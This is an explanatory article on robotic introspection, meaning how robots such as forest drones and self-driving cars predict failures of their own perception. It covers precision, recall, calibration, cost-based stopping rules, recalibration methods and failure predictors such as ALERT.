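# Robotic introspection: predicting perception failures and acting on the warning

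## What it means for a robot to predict its own perception failures

Robotic introspection is a robot's estimate of how reliable its own perception is in its current situation. Perception is the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as that a tree stands four metres ahead or that the lane is clear. These descriptions are sometimes wrong, and the rest of the robot's software usually acts on them anyway. An introspective robot also has a failure predictor, which estimates before the robot acts how likely the description is to be wrong, or how wrong it is. Papers also call this component a monitor or an introspection function. Researchers have built failure predictors for drones, ground robots, robot arms and road vehicles.

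### From an error to a crash

A small drone flying through a forest shows how an error in one part of a robot's software can affect the rest. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that avoids trees using a single forward-facing camera. Software on a ground station compares pixel brightness across successive frames to work out how the camera has moved and how far away the visible surfaces are. It produces a depth map, an image in which each measured pixel carries a distance, and uses it to build a local three-dimensional map. A planner then scores 78 candidate five-metre paths through the local map, weighing the distance to the goal against a penalty for collision, and the drone follows the best one.

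Suppose that low sun shines between the trunks. Glare over-exposes part of the image, leaving the pixels there nearly white, so a method that compares brightness has almost no differences to use. It assigns a trunk inside the glare a wrong distance, or none. The map then shows open space where the trunk stands, and the planner picks a path through it because that path scores well. The drone hits the tree even though the planner and flight controller worked as designed. In the real test flights, a pilot overrode the commands before an impending crash, and the images that the team's failure predictor flagged included over-exposed ones.

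People often use the word "failure" for several different stages. A perception error is any difference between the robot's description of its surroundings and the surroundings themselves. Depth maps contain many such errors, such as a trunk 4.0 metres away that appears at 4.1. A perception failure is an error large enough to matter for the task, such as a trunk missing from the drone's path. A task failure occurs when the robot does not do what its operators want, for example when it collides with a tree or hovers in front of a thicket without making progress. A task failure is catastrophic if the harm is severe or irreversible, which is true of the collision but not the hovering.

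Most perception errors do not lead to an accident. *The missing link* (2021), a proposal for arguing that the perception components of automated cars are safe, defines a misperception as any output that differs from the correct one. Only some misperceptions are hazardous. Missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be benign. The danger also depends on the car's planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) illustrates this with the same undetected car in two traffic scenes. In one, the automated vehicle's planned path probably runs into the undetected car, and in the other the two never meet. Antonante, Veer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also warn that a seemingly minor mistake can ruin a plan, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger.

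How long a perception failure lasts also matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its perception detected only part of the time. The share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection up to about 75% and then stopped rising. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. If the car loses the leading vehicle for only a tenth of a second at a time, it has time to brake, but it may not if the same number of missed frames come in one unbroken stretch.

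*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, September 2026) measures how loosely a robot's actions depend on its perception. Cong and Luong ran an object detector at low and at high image resolution on 3,376 frames of recorded driving, and passed each list of objects to a simple controller that could keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. They scored the commands with a loss that penalises braking too little, braking without need and changing command. Switching to high resolution changed that loss on 273 frames, about 8%. The frames came from 85 scenes, none at night or in rain. Cong and Luong judged each frame on its own, so the figure leaves out errors that build up over several seconds.

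Some of the changes made things worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position from the image and placed it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Across several data sets and controllers, between 34% and 62% of the switches that made any difference were harmful, so removing a perception error evidently does not always prevent a task failure.

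Catastrophic failures matter even though they are rare, but a robot that stopped for every perception error would hardly move. Antonante and colleagues made this point about cars, where perception errors are frequent enough that a safety manoeuvre each time would ruin performance. Engineers also have very few catastrophes to learn from directly. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, gave this scarcity as their reason for splitting the problem in two. Their robot first learns to predict perception errors, which are plentiful, and then learns which of them lead to navigation failures.

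### Precision, recall, confidence and calibration

Four counts describe a detector's performance. For example, an obstacle detector might classify 1,000 stretches of forest path, of which 100 are blocked. It reports 90 stretches as blocked, and 80 of them are. Those 80 are true positives, and the 10 clear stretches it reported as blocked are false positives. The 20 blocked stretches it missed are false negatives, and the 890 it correctly reported as clear are true negatives.

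Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector reports, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Engineers can usually raise one by letting the other fall. With a lower threshold, the same detector might report 200 stretches as blocked and catch 98 of the 100 real obstacles, which would raise recall to 98% and lower precision to 49%.

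Which mistake is worse depends on the machine. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a false negative in a self-driving car can mean that the vehicle does not brake when it should, and a false positive that it brakes unnecessarily. Errors in distance and speed can be classified the same way, since overestimating the distance to a car has much the same effect as failing to detect it. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) noted that the ranking reverses for automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, where a needless emergency stop is worse than a missed chance to brake.

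The same vocabulary also applies to the failure predictor, so a reader has to check which component a paper's counts describe. A "positive" is an obstacle for an obstacle detector but a warning for a failure predictor.

| | Obstacle detector | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | reports a trunk that is there | warns, and perception is failing |
| False positive | reports a trunk that is not there | warns, although perception is good enough (a false alarm) |
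| True negative | reports a clear path, and it is clear | gives no warning, and perception is good enough |
| False negative | misses a trunk | gives no warning, although perception is failing (a missed failure) |

In glare, the drone's detector may miss a trunk (a false negative) while the predictor correctly warns of the failure (a true positive). This is a good result because the warning gives the drone a reason to stop.

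Precision and recall count answers as right or wrong. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being right. If the detector calls one stretch "blocked" with 95% confidence and another with 55%, and both are blocked, they count the same towards precision and recall. A planner could treat them quite differently, provided the percentages reflect how often the detector is right.

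Calibration measures whether a detector's confidence matches how often it is right. If 90 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right, the detector is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident, and a planner that allowed for 10 mistakes will have to handle 30.

Good calibration alone does not let a detector warn of its errors. The detector in the example was right on 970 of 1,000 stretches. If it gave every answer a confidence of 97%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that confidence to tell the 30 wrong answers from the rest. Such a detector lacks the ability to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, for which Grimmett and colleagues coined the term introspective capacity.

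### What the word introspection covers

An ordinary robot passes data from its sensors to perception, then to a planner, and then to its motors. Daftry and colleagues described introspection as a separate process that observes these layers and sends them an estimate of how reliable the robot's current state is. The drone's planner uses this estimate to determine how far to rely on the depth map of the forest. The estimate doesn't change the map itself.

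Daftry and colleagues built a function that takes in images and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A high number means that perception will probably fail on that input. The dictionary definition of introspection they borrowed mentions self-awareness and the contemplation of one's own thoughts, but the word doesn't imply consciousness here.

Introspection about perception is also narrower than a robot's judgement of its own competence. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) proposed five indicators of how competent a machine is at a task, including the quality of its planning algorithm and how well its goals match what the user wants. A robot that perceives everything correctly can still plan badly, and a predictor of perception failures will not detect that.

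The term "robot introspection" was in use before it was applied to perception. Fox, Ghallab and colleagues (2006), in *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models*, used it for a statistical model of a robot's own behaviour. The robot's controller can use this model to infer from noisy sensor readings whether the robot is approaching an object, grasping it or knocking into it. For Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, introspection likewise helps a robot identify what it is doing at all times, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

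The research that led to failure predictors began with Aaron Morris's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), on robots that map mines, tunnels, caves and sewers. Morris started from "operational uncertainty", a robot's doubt about its own state after an unexpected disturbance, a hardware fault or a situation that breaks its software's assumptions. Daftry and colleagues credit him with bringing introspection into robotics. Morris's own claim, that he was the first to develop it for a robot working in the field, is safer given the article by Fox and colleagues a year earlier. He set perception aside as a well-studied problem and monitored the robot's computational state instead.

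Researchers at Oxford applied the idea to perception. For Grimmett and colleagues, introspection concerned a classifier's confidence in its decision, such as whether an image shows a traffic light, rather than the decision itself. The Carnegie Mellon drone then used a separate model that gave one score for a whole image. A single score can indicate that the drone's current view may be unreliable, but it does not show whether the problem is the glare on the left or the branches on the right. Rabiee and colleagues describe later work that estimated the probability of an error in each region of the sensor data, such as each small patch of a camera image, so that a robot could steer around the doubtful part of the scene.

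Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, went from whether and where to how much. In simplified notation they wrote a robot's estimate as

x̂ = x + e, with e drawn from φ(z, y).

Here x is the true state, such as the distance to a trunk, x̂ is the robot's estimate, and e is the error. The distribution φ gives the probability of errors of each size. It changes with z, the current sensor readings, and y, any earlier estimates the perception software relies on. Rabiee and Biswas's introspection function takes in z and y and returns an approximation of φ. For a trunk with clearly textured bark it might predict an error of a few centimetres, and for a trunk in glare an error of a metre or more. Unlike a yes-or-no warning, this prediction lets a planner leave more room on one side and lets software that combines several sensors give the doubtful one less weight.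 In their designs, Rabiee and Biswas often simplified the task by predicting only the size of an error, not its direction.

The value of a perception-failure predictor depends on whether the robot can tell that its perception is wrong, how it learns to do so, and whether the warning prevents harm.

A robot may not be able to tell that its depth estimates are wrong, because the failure predictor often has to work from the same glare-filled image as the depth software. Rabiee and Biswas distinguished two causes of perception failure. The perception model may not fit the situation, as when a network trained only on outdoor scenes receives an indoor image (an out-of-distribution input), or the data may be poor, as in a deep shadow. A check for unfamiliar inputs can catch the indoor image but may miss the shadow, since the training data may contain thousands like it. The failure predictor is also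 a learned model, and Rabiee and Biswas acknowledged that it makes mistakes on inputs unlike its own training data.

To learn to predict its perception failures, a robot needs examples of known perception errors, but a drone in a forest has no correct map to check its perception against. Rabiee and Biswas wanted to avoid labelling errors by hand, which is laborious and covers only the places people have labelled.

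A correct warning helps only if it comes in time and the robot has something safer to do. The Carnegie Mellon drone flew at 1.5 metres per second, so it would reach a tree trunk three metres ahead in two seconds. It would have to compute the warning and brake within that time.

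## Why precision and recall are not enough

Engineers usually compare detectors by precision and recall, but these figures do not show whether a detector gives low confidence to its own wrong answers. A detector that does so already supplies a warning, and a robot that carries one may not need a separate failure predictor. *Knowing When We Don't Know* (Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a traffic light that five classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) all mistook for background. Two gave that answer with high uncertainty and three with high confidence. A car could respond to an uncertain answer by slowing down or taking another look, but a confident answer gives it no reason to do so.

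They argued from such cases that a robot should choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and they extended the argument in their journal article. A collision is far worse than a delay, and the robot takes the dangerous action only when its confidence is high. By their argument, a confident mistake therefore leads to a far greater loss than a hesitant one, but the two count equally in precision and recall computed at a single threshold.

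### The stopping rule

Expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. For an action a and possible states of the world C₁, C₂ and so on,

L(a) = Σ L(a, Cᵢ) p(Cᵢ),

where L(a, Cᵢ) is the cost of taking action a when the world is in state Cᵢ, and p(Cᵢ) is the probability of that state according to the classifier. Grimmett and colleagues worked with the simplest case, in which the path is either clear or blocked and the robot can either go or stop.

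Suppose that hitting an obstacle costs 100, a needless stop costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the detector gives an obstacle the probability p, then

expected loss of going = 100p
expected loss of stopping = 1 − p.

Going is the better choice only if 100p is less than 1 − p, which means p must be below 1/101, or just under 1%. More generally, if a collision is r times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should go only when p is below 1/(1 + r). If the two are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the threshold Grimmett and colleagues used to calculate precision and recall. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem of learning and making decisions when different errors carry different penalties.

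Grimmett and colleagues advised engineers to specify how bad each kind of error is and let the rule produce the threshold, because people can usually judge how much worse a collision is than a delay more easily than they can pick a probability. This works only if the probabilities are sensible. If a detector assigns a probability of one in a million to a real pedestrian, the robot will drive on unless its designers have rated a collision about a million times as bad as a delay, and at that setting it would hardly ever move.

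### Two detectors with the same precision and recall

Two detectors process the same 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain an obstacle, and report an obstacle whenever they assign it a probability above one half. Each misses 10 obstacles and raises 10 false detections, so both have 90% precision and 90% recall. However, the overconfident detector assigns a probability of 0.001 to each obstacle it misses, while the hesitant detector assigns 0.3. Both assign a probability below 1/101 to each of the 890 clear scenes they classify correctly.

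| Scenes | Number | Overconfident detector | Hesitant detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, reported | 90 | robot stops, cost 0 | robot stops, cost 0 |
| Obstacle, missed | 10 | robot goes, cost 1,000 | robot stops, cost 0 |
| Clear, reported as blocked | 10 | robot stops, cost 10 | robot stops, cost 10 |
| Clear, reported as clear | 890 | robot goes, cost 0 | robot goes, cost 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

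The robot with the hesitant detector hits nothing, because 0.3 is far above 1/101, though below one half. The overconfident detector is worse than no detector. Without a detector, a robot could stop at all 1,000 scenes and incur a penalty of 1 for each of the 900 clear ones, a total of 900.

The hesitant detector's advantage depends on being sure about most of the clear scenes. Each collision it avoids offsets 100 needless stops, so avoiding ten offsets 1,000. If it also gave 0.3 to 500 of the clear scenes, its total would rise from 10 to 510, and the robot would stop at 610 of the 1,000 scenes. Obstacles are also often rarer than one scene in ten. If the same 100 obstacles were spread among 10,000 scenes, and the hesitant detector were unsure about a fifth of the 9,890 clear scenes it classifies correctly, the robot would make 1,978 extra stops. Its total would then be 1,988, nearly twice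 the total with the overconfident detector.

An engineer could object that the mistake was using a threshold of one half. At a threshold of 1/101, the overconfident detector still has 90% precision and 90% recall, but the hesitant detector has 91% precision and 100% recall, so precision and recall do distinguish the two. This objection is fair, and it means the argument applies only to precision and recall at a threshold unrelated to the costs.

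A precision-recall curve, which plots the two figures at every threshold, is not enough either, because it depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the scenes. Dividing all of the hesitant detector's scores below one half by 100 leaves the order and the curve unchanged. But the missed obstacles now score 0.003, which is below 1/101, so the robot drives into all ten.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on which error is worse. Automatic emergency braking reverses the penalties, as described in the previous section. Suppose a needless emergency stop has a penalty of 100, and a missed chance to brake has a penalty of 1 because the driver can still react. The system should then brake only if the probability of an obstacle is above 100/101, or about 99%. The ten missed obstacles add 10 to each detector's total whether they scored 0.001 or 0.3, so any difference comes from the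 ten false detections. Suppose the hesitant detector gave those false detections 0.995, the overconfident one gave them 0.6, and both gave the real obstacles they reported more than 99%. The total penalty would be 1,010 for the hesitant detector and 10 for the overconfident one. A detector that suits a driverless car may therefore be a poor choice for a braking assistant, even on the same road.

### Why averaging over models raises uncertainty

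To compare classifiers, Grimmett and colleagues needed a single number for how uncertain an answer is. They used normalised entropy. For c classes with probabilities p₁ to p_c it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ.

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. For an obstacle detector, a probability of 0.5 gives 1, a probability of 0.3 gives 0.88, and a probability of 0.001 gives 0.01. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same value, so entropy measures how uncertain an answer is without showing which answer it was. Some researchers instead use the difference in probability between the two most likely classes. The two measures behave similarly when there are two classes, but with more than two, only entropy takes every class into account.

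One possible explanation for why some classifiers are more uncertain than others is how they learn. A support vector machine, a standard tool in robotics at the time, finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes of training examples. LogitBoost combines many small decision trees into one boundary. Both methods then use an S-shaped curve to turn a score into a probability. With a straight boundary, the score grows with distance from the boundary, so an input far from it gets a probability near 0 or 1, even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

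Many other boundaries would have fitted the training examples about as well. A Gaussian process classifier averages over all of them, giving more weight to those that the training data make more likely:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | m, x) p(m | data) dm.

Here x is the new input, y is its class, and m is one possible model, or boundary. Close to the training examples, the plausible boundaries mostly coincide because they all have to separate the same points. Further away, they diverge. Suppose five equally plausible boundaries give a strange object probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.02 of being an obstacle. The average is 0.53, which is close to complete uncertainty. A classifier that kept only one of these boundaries might have output 0.99.

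The average helps only if unfamiliar objects are far from the training data. A classifier measures distance with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the kernel does not necessarily give a new kind of object a low similarity score. Grimmett and colleagues conceded this and questioned whether such distance was a sound basis for uncertainty.

### The comparison of seven classifiers

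Their journal article compared two support vector machines, LogitBoost, two Gaussian process classifiers, a random forest and an informative vector machine. The random forest has 500 decision trees, and the probability it assigns to a class is the share of trees that vote for that class. The informative vector machine is a faster approximation of a Gaussian process classifier that keeps only some of the training examples, in this case 40%.

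In one test, Grimmett and colleagues trained each of the seven classifiers to tell German stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All of them classified new images of the two signs perfectly. The researchers then gave the classifiers five kinds of sign that had not appeared in training, such as "keep left" and "roadworks ahead". Neither available answer is right for such a sign, so the classifiers should output high uncertainty. The researchers repeated the test forty times with new samples of images.

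In another test, the classifiers had to find traffic lights in Paris, cars in a German city, and pedestrians. The table gives results for the traffic lights and cars, together with the range of average uncertainty over the five unseen signs.

| Classifier | Traffic lights: precision / recall | Cars: precision / recall | Normalised entropy on unseen signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.967 / 0.910 | 0.813 / 0.709 | 0.177 to 0.705 |
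| Non-linear support vector machine | 0.996 / 0.920 | 0.836 / 0.749 | 0.407 to 0.641 |
| LogitBoost | 0.978 / 0.908 | 0.826 / 0.681 | 0.008 to 0.059 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.988 / 0.899 | 0.816 / 0.708 | 0.569 to 0.925 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.992 / 0.912 | 0.853 / 0.735 | 0.546 to 0.934 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.995 / 0.916 | 0.868 / 0.725 | 0.539 to 0.931 |
| Random forest | 1.000 / 0.897 | 0.894 / 0.551 | 0.394 to 0.904 |

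The classifiers had similar precision and recall on traffic lights, but their confidence differed greatly on unseen signs. LogitBoost was almost certain about these signs, although it had no basis for judging them, while the Gaussian process classifiers were much less certain. All seven classifiers except the linear support vector machine were most confident about the 70 km/h sign, probably because it resembles the sign that prohibits lorries.

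The Gaussian process classifiers also gave more of their correct answers with low confidence. Grimmett and colleagues accepted this drawback because a robot can respond to low confidence by gathering more data or asking a person. Low confidence can also help identify which images are worth labelling. *Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to map-making. The random forest, however, was too uncertain. Its probabilities were rarely far from one half whether it was right or wrong, and Grimmett and colleagues judged it perhaps introspective but not very useful.

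Grimmett and colleagues' count of catastrophic decisions seemed to be decisive evidence. There were 44 for the linear support vector machine, 17 for the non-linear one, 10 for LogitBoost, and none for the other four. These numbers are not reliable, because the team later reported in a correction that a fault in the step that turned the support vector machines' scores into probabilities had affected this count and all of their decision experiments. The machines never returned a probability between roughly zero (less than one in a million) and 0.0025. Some scores that should have fallen in this gap came out below it, so some wrong answers looked far more confident than they should have.

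Such a small fault did so much damage because of the stopping rule. The experiments fixed the penalty for a false detection at 1 and raised the penalty for a missed object from 1 to 10 million. When the two penalties are equal, the total penalty is the number of errors, so classifiers with similar precision and recall score about the same. The fault begins to matter only when the penalty for a miss is more than about 400 times the penalty for a false detection, because the threshold then falls below 0.0025. When the penalty for a miss reaches 10 million, the robot may go only if the probability of an obstacle is below one in ten million, which is too small to verify with a test set of a few thousand images.

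Repairing the fault markedly improved the non-linear support vector machine. On traffic lights, the linear one still incurred higher penalties than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both support vector machines still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before. Additional runs on cars revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear Gaussian process classifier, one of the supposedly safer methods. Only the random forest avoided heavily penalised errors on all three data sets, because all its predictions were uncertain. Grimmett and colleagues still found the Gaussian process classifiers slightly more introspective, but they withdrew the claim that this led to consistently better decisions. The correction did not include a new count of catastrophic decisions.

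They supported the general argument with a simulation instead, comparing two imaginary classifiers that were each wrong a quarter of the time. The first was equally likely to be wrong whatever probability it gave, and the second was wrong only when its probability was near one half. At every ratio of costs, the second classifier cost no more than the first, and sometimes less. This confirms the logic of the two-detector example, but it can't show that any real classifier behaves that way.

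The rankings themselves are now out of date. Grimmett and colleagues trained the object detectors on 700 to 750 examples each, using hand-designed image features, and left deep neural networks for later work. They deliberately kept the training sets small so that rare errors would show up in a test of limited size.

### Recalibrating the scores

An engineer can correct bad probabilities after training by running the detector on labelled images held back from training, comparing its confidence with how often it was right, and fitting a correction. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw score to probability. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that never falls. Temperature scaling, a common choice for neural networks, divides their raw outputs by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards the middle.

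Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged earlier evidence that recalibration works well for support vector machines, and they applied Platt scaling to their own. The recalibrated classifiers could still be overconfident about unseen signs. In *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*, Blair, Thompson and Robertson described a similar problem with pedestrian detectors, which were accurate but could not indicate which detections were doubtful. They compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression with Gaussian process classifiers on that task.

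Suppose the overconfident detector from the earlier example gives 0.001 to all 900 scenes that it classifies as clear, including the 10 that contain an obstacle. The true frequency of obstacles in these scenes is 1.1%, about eleven times that score. Recalibrating with a T of about 1.54 corrects the score to 0.011. But 0.011 is slightly above 1/101, so the robot now stops at every scene. Recalibration therefore reduces the total cost from 1,010 to 900, which is the same as the cost of never moving.

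The recalibrated score is accurate on average but still useless for choosing between scenes, like the detector in the previous section that gave every answer its average confidence of 97%. This kind of recalibration gives scenes with equal scores the same corrected score. If ten blocked scenes and 890 clear ones have the same score, the robot needs other information to separate them.

Recalibration also depends on how well the held-back images match what the robot meets later. If an engineer fits the correction on images from clear days, the same raw score may go with many more errors in fog. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the usual methods need labelled examples from the new conditions to correct this. A robot that has just driven into fog has none. The paper proposes estimating the model's accuracy from unlabelled data in the new conditions and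 calibrating to that estimate, so the method depends on the estimate being realistic.

### Current networks under changed conditions

Recent studies mostly report expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. An error of 0.05 means the weighted average gap is five percentage points.

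A low expected calibration error does not guarantee safe decisions. Before any correction, the overconfident detector is about one percentage point too sure about nine-tenths of its answers. If it is well calibrated on the rest, its expected calibration error is only 0.009, but the robot still hits ten obstacles. The stopping rule depends on whether a score of 0.1% corresponds to an actual probability of 0.1% or 1.1%, and that difference has little effect on an average over all answers.

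Even by this lenient measure, the evidence on current networks is mixed. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on 97 altered or more difficult versions of it. As earlier research would suggest, the older models were overconfident on the worst-affected images, and their calibration error grew as the corruption got heavier. The newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, started out underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ordinary test images with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an error of 0.038.

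On ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the test set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. The newer models' improvement is partly luck, because unfamiliar images raise every model's confidence relative to its accuracy, and this offsets some of the underconfidence the newer models started with.

Recalibration can improve confidence estimates on ordinary images but worsen them on heavily corrupted ones, so testing only on ordinary images can miss the problem. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images, every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA worse calibrated than no correction. Temperature scaling raised EVA's error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

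Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in conditions, such as a different hospital scanner or a different location for wildlife cameras. Models built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several networks was still one of the most effective ways to keep predictions calibrated when conditions changed, which fits the older argument for averaging over models. For a single network, adding a few unrelated pictures, here photographs of textures, to the images used for calibration worked best. Methods designed for changed conditions did not reliably beat simpler ones.

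Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under changed conditions often came with worse calibration on familiar data. If this makes the robot underconfident on ordinary days, it will stop needlessly, as it did with the hesitant detector.

Results from 2026 give little reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error rose steadily with the severity of image corruption for every method it tested, including its own. Its method still had the lowest error among those that did not use extra unfamiliar images. The underconfidence that protected some of Hekler and colleagues' models isn't universal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models for satellite and other geographic images and found that calibration on clean data was a poor predictor of calibration under changed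 conditions. Models pretrained on images of the Earth had larger errors than general-purpose ones at every combination of corruption and severity, and they tended to be overconfident.

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and none used a robot. Obstacle detection is harder in one respect, because a detector has to find objects as well as name them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new surroundings, reports that detectors often become miscalibrated there. They may be overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary with the kind of object, its size and its position in the image. A single correction for the whole detector could then make its confidence more reliable for large nearby cars but less reliable for small distant pedestrians. A detector's confidence may therefore be misleading in the unfamiliar conditions where a robot most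 needs it, which is one reason some researchers train a separate failure predictor.

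## Judging the input instead of the output

A robot can look for signs of a perception failure in the uncertainty its perception software reports, in the novelty of the sensor input, or in the output of a separate model trained to predict failures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noted that separate research fields had developed around these approaches, each with its own tests, although all aimed to catch a classifier's mistakes.

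### Three sources of a reliability estimate

Perception software can estimate its own uncertainty in several ways. For a classifier, the simplest score is the probability of the most likely class, called the maximum softmax probability after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. An ensemble applies the averaging described in the previous section to several separately trained networks. Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network by processing the same image many times (50 in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments) and randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. Software that estimates geometry attaches a variance to each distance, or a covariance to several linked quantities, such as the three coordinates of a position.

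The depth software on the Carnegie Mellon drone stores each distance as an inverse depth (one divided by the distance) together with a variance. In *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used this variance to allow for errors in the estimates. Their planner scored each path on three maps, one with the best estimates, one with every inverse depth a standard deviation higher, and one with every inverse depth a standard deviation lower. If a trunk has an inverse depth of 0.25 per metre with a standard deviation of 0.05, the maps place it at 4.0, 3.3 and 5.0 metres. The drone took the path with the lowest average risk of collision. In sparse forest it flew up to 78% further between pilot interventions than with the best estimates alone.

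A novelty score measures how far an input is from the training data, and computing it requires no examples of failure. Researchers usually compute it from the features inside a network, because raw pixels change with every small movement of the camera. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average training example relative to the spread of the examples, so a small departure counts for a lot in a direction where the examples hardly vary.

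A learned failure predictor must be trained on past inputs, each labeled with how well the perception system handled it. It can then score a new input without using the perception system's output.

These estimates can disagree. Suppose a company trained a car's perception system in a region without snow. Low sun on a road the car drives every day is familiar but hard. A lorry with an unusual paint pattern, straight ahead in good light, is unfamiliar but easy. A snowstorm at night is both unfamiliar and hard.

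| Source of the estimate | Glare on a known road | Unusual lorry in good light | First snowstorm at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception's own uncertainty | warns if the lost contrast makes the answer less certain | probably no warning, because the lorry is easy to detect | unpredictable, because the answer may be wrong and confident |
| Novelty of the input | probably a missed failure, because the training data contain many images with glare | probably a false alarm | warns |
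| Learned failure predictor | warns if its training data include failures in glare | unpredictable, though clear images may score as safe | unpredictable, because it has no examples of snow |

A novelty score can raise false alarms and miss failures because it measures only how unfamiliar an input is. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, a classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly classify an ape of a breed it has never seen and misclassify a familiar one. They criticised research on out-of-distribution inputs because its stated purpose was to detect wrong answers, but it tested whether a score detects unfamiliar images.

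### ALERT, a failure predictor for any vision system

The drone's method of scoring the image alone comes from *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014). They reasoned that a model may be able to identify a difficult image even when no available system can interpret it correctly. Fingerprint researchers already used scan quality to predict whether a match would succeed.

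Zhang and colleagues called their predictor ALERT. To train it, they ran a vision system on a set of images, recorded its accuracy on each, and fitted a support vector machine to predict that accuracy from 14 kinds of general image features, such as colour, texture and lines. Once trained, ALERT predicts accuracy from the image alone, so a robot could discard a bad frame before the vision system processes it.

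Most of the tests used systems unrelated to robots, including one that predicts how memorable a photograph is. One test used images from a ground robot's camera, and the vision system labelled each pixel as grass, asphalt, tree or one of five other classes. The images that ALERT scored as least reliable had strong shadows or poor exposure.

If engineers can predict a vision system's failures, they should arguably use that knowledge to improve the system. Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons why this may not work. Some vision systems do not learn from data, so engineers cannot retrain them. Even when a system does learn, knowing that its labelling of a whole image is wrong reveals little about the right labelling. The second reason applies well to depth maps but less well to a yes-or-no classifier, where a wrong "no" means "yes". They conceded that for such classifiers, ALERT might only identify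 images on which nobody should trust the answer, such as a black-and-white photograph when the question is whether something is red.

ALERT beat random guessing in every test. However, where the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone.

ALERT did predict failures better than the systems' own confidence scores in most tests on visual attributes, such as whether an animal has stripes. The attribute classifiers had to handle categories absent from their training data. ALERT had learned from their mistakes on some of these new categories, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on others. In this experiment ALERT received the classifiers' outputs instead of the image, so its advantage came from training on failures rather than from extra visual information.

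Zhang and colleagues also gave a system 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They reported that ALERT could multiply a system's points by up to seven. This conflicts with their statement that they counted 65% of the answers as right. A system that always answers would then average 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points, and even a perfect predictor of its errors could raise this only to 0.65. If 65% of the answers were wrong, the average would start at 0.025 and could rise to 0.35. They probably swapped the two percentages, in which case the sevenfold gain went to a system that was wrong most of the time.

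### The drone's failure predictor

Daftry and colleagues replaced ALERT's hand-designed features with features learned by a neural network, and they added motion as an input. Their predictor has two branches, both with the layout of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. One branch processes a single frame, reduced to 227 by 227 pixels. The other processes optical flow from several consecutive frames, which records how far each part of the image has moved from one frame to the next. Motion matters because the drone's depth software often loses track when the camera rotates quickly, even though a single frame may look good at that moment.

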